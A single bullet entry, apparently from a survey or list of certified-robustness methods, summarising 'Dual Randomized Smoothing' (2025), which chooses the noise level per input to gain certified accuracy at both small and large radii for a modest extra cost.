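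- *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level separately for each input. It reports strong certified accuracy at both small and large radii, which no single σ can provide, with only a modest increase in computation.
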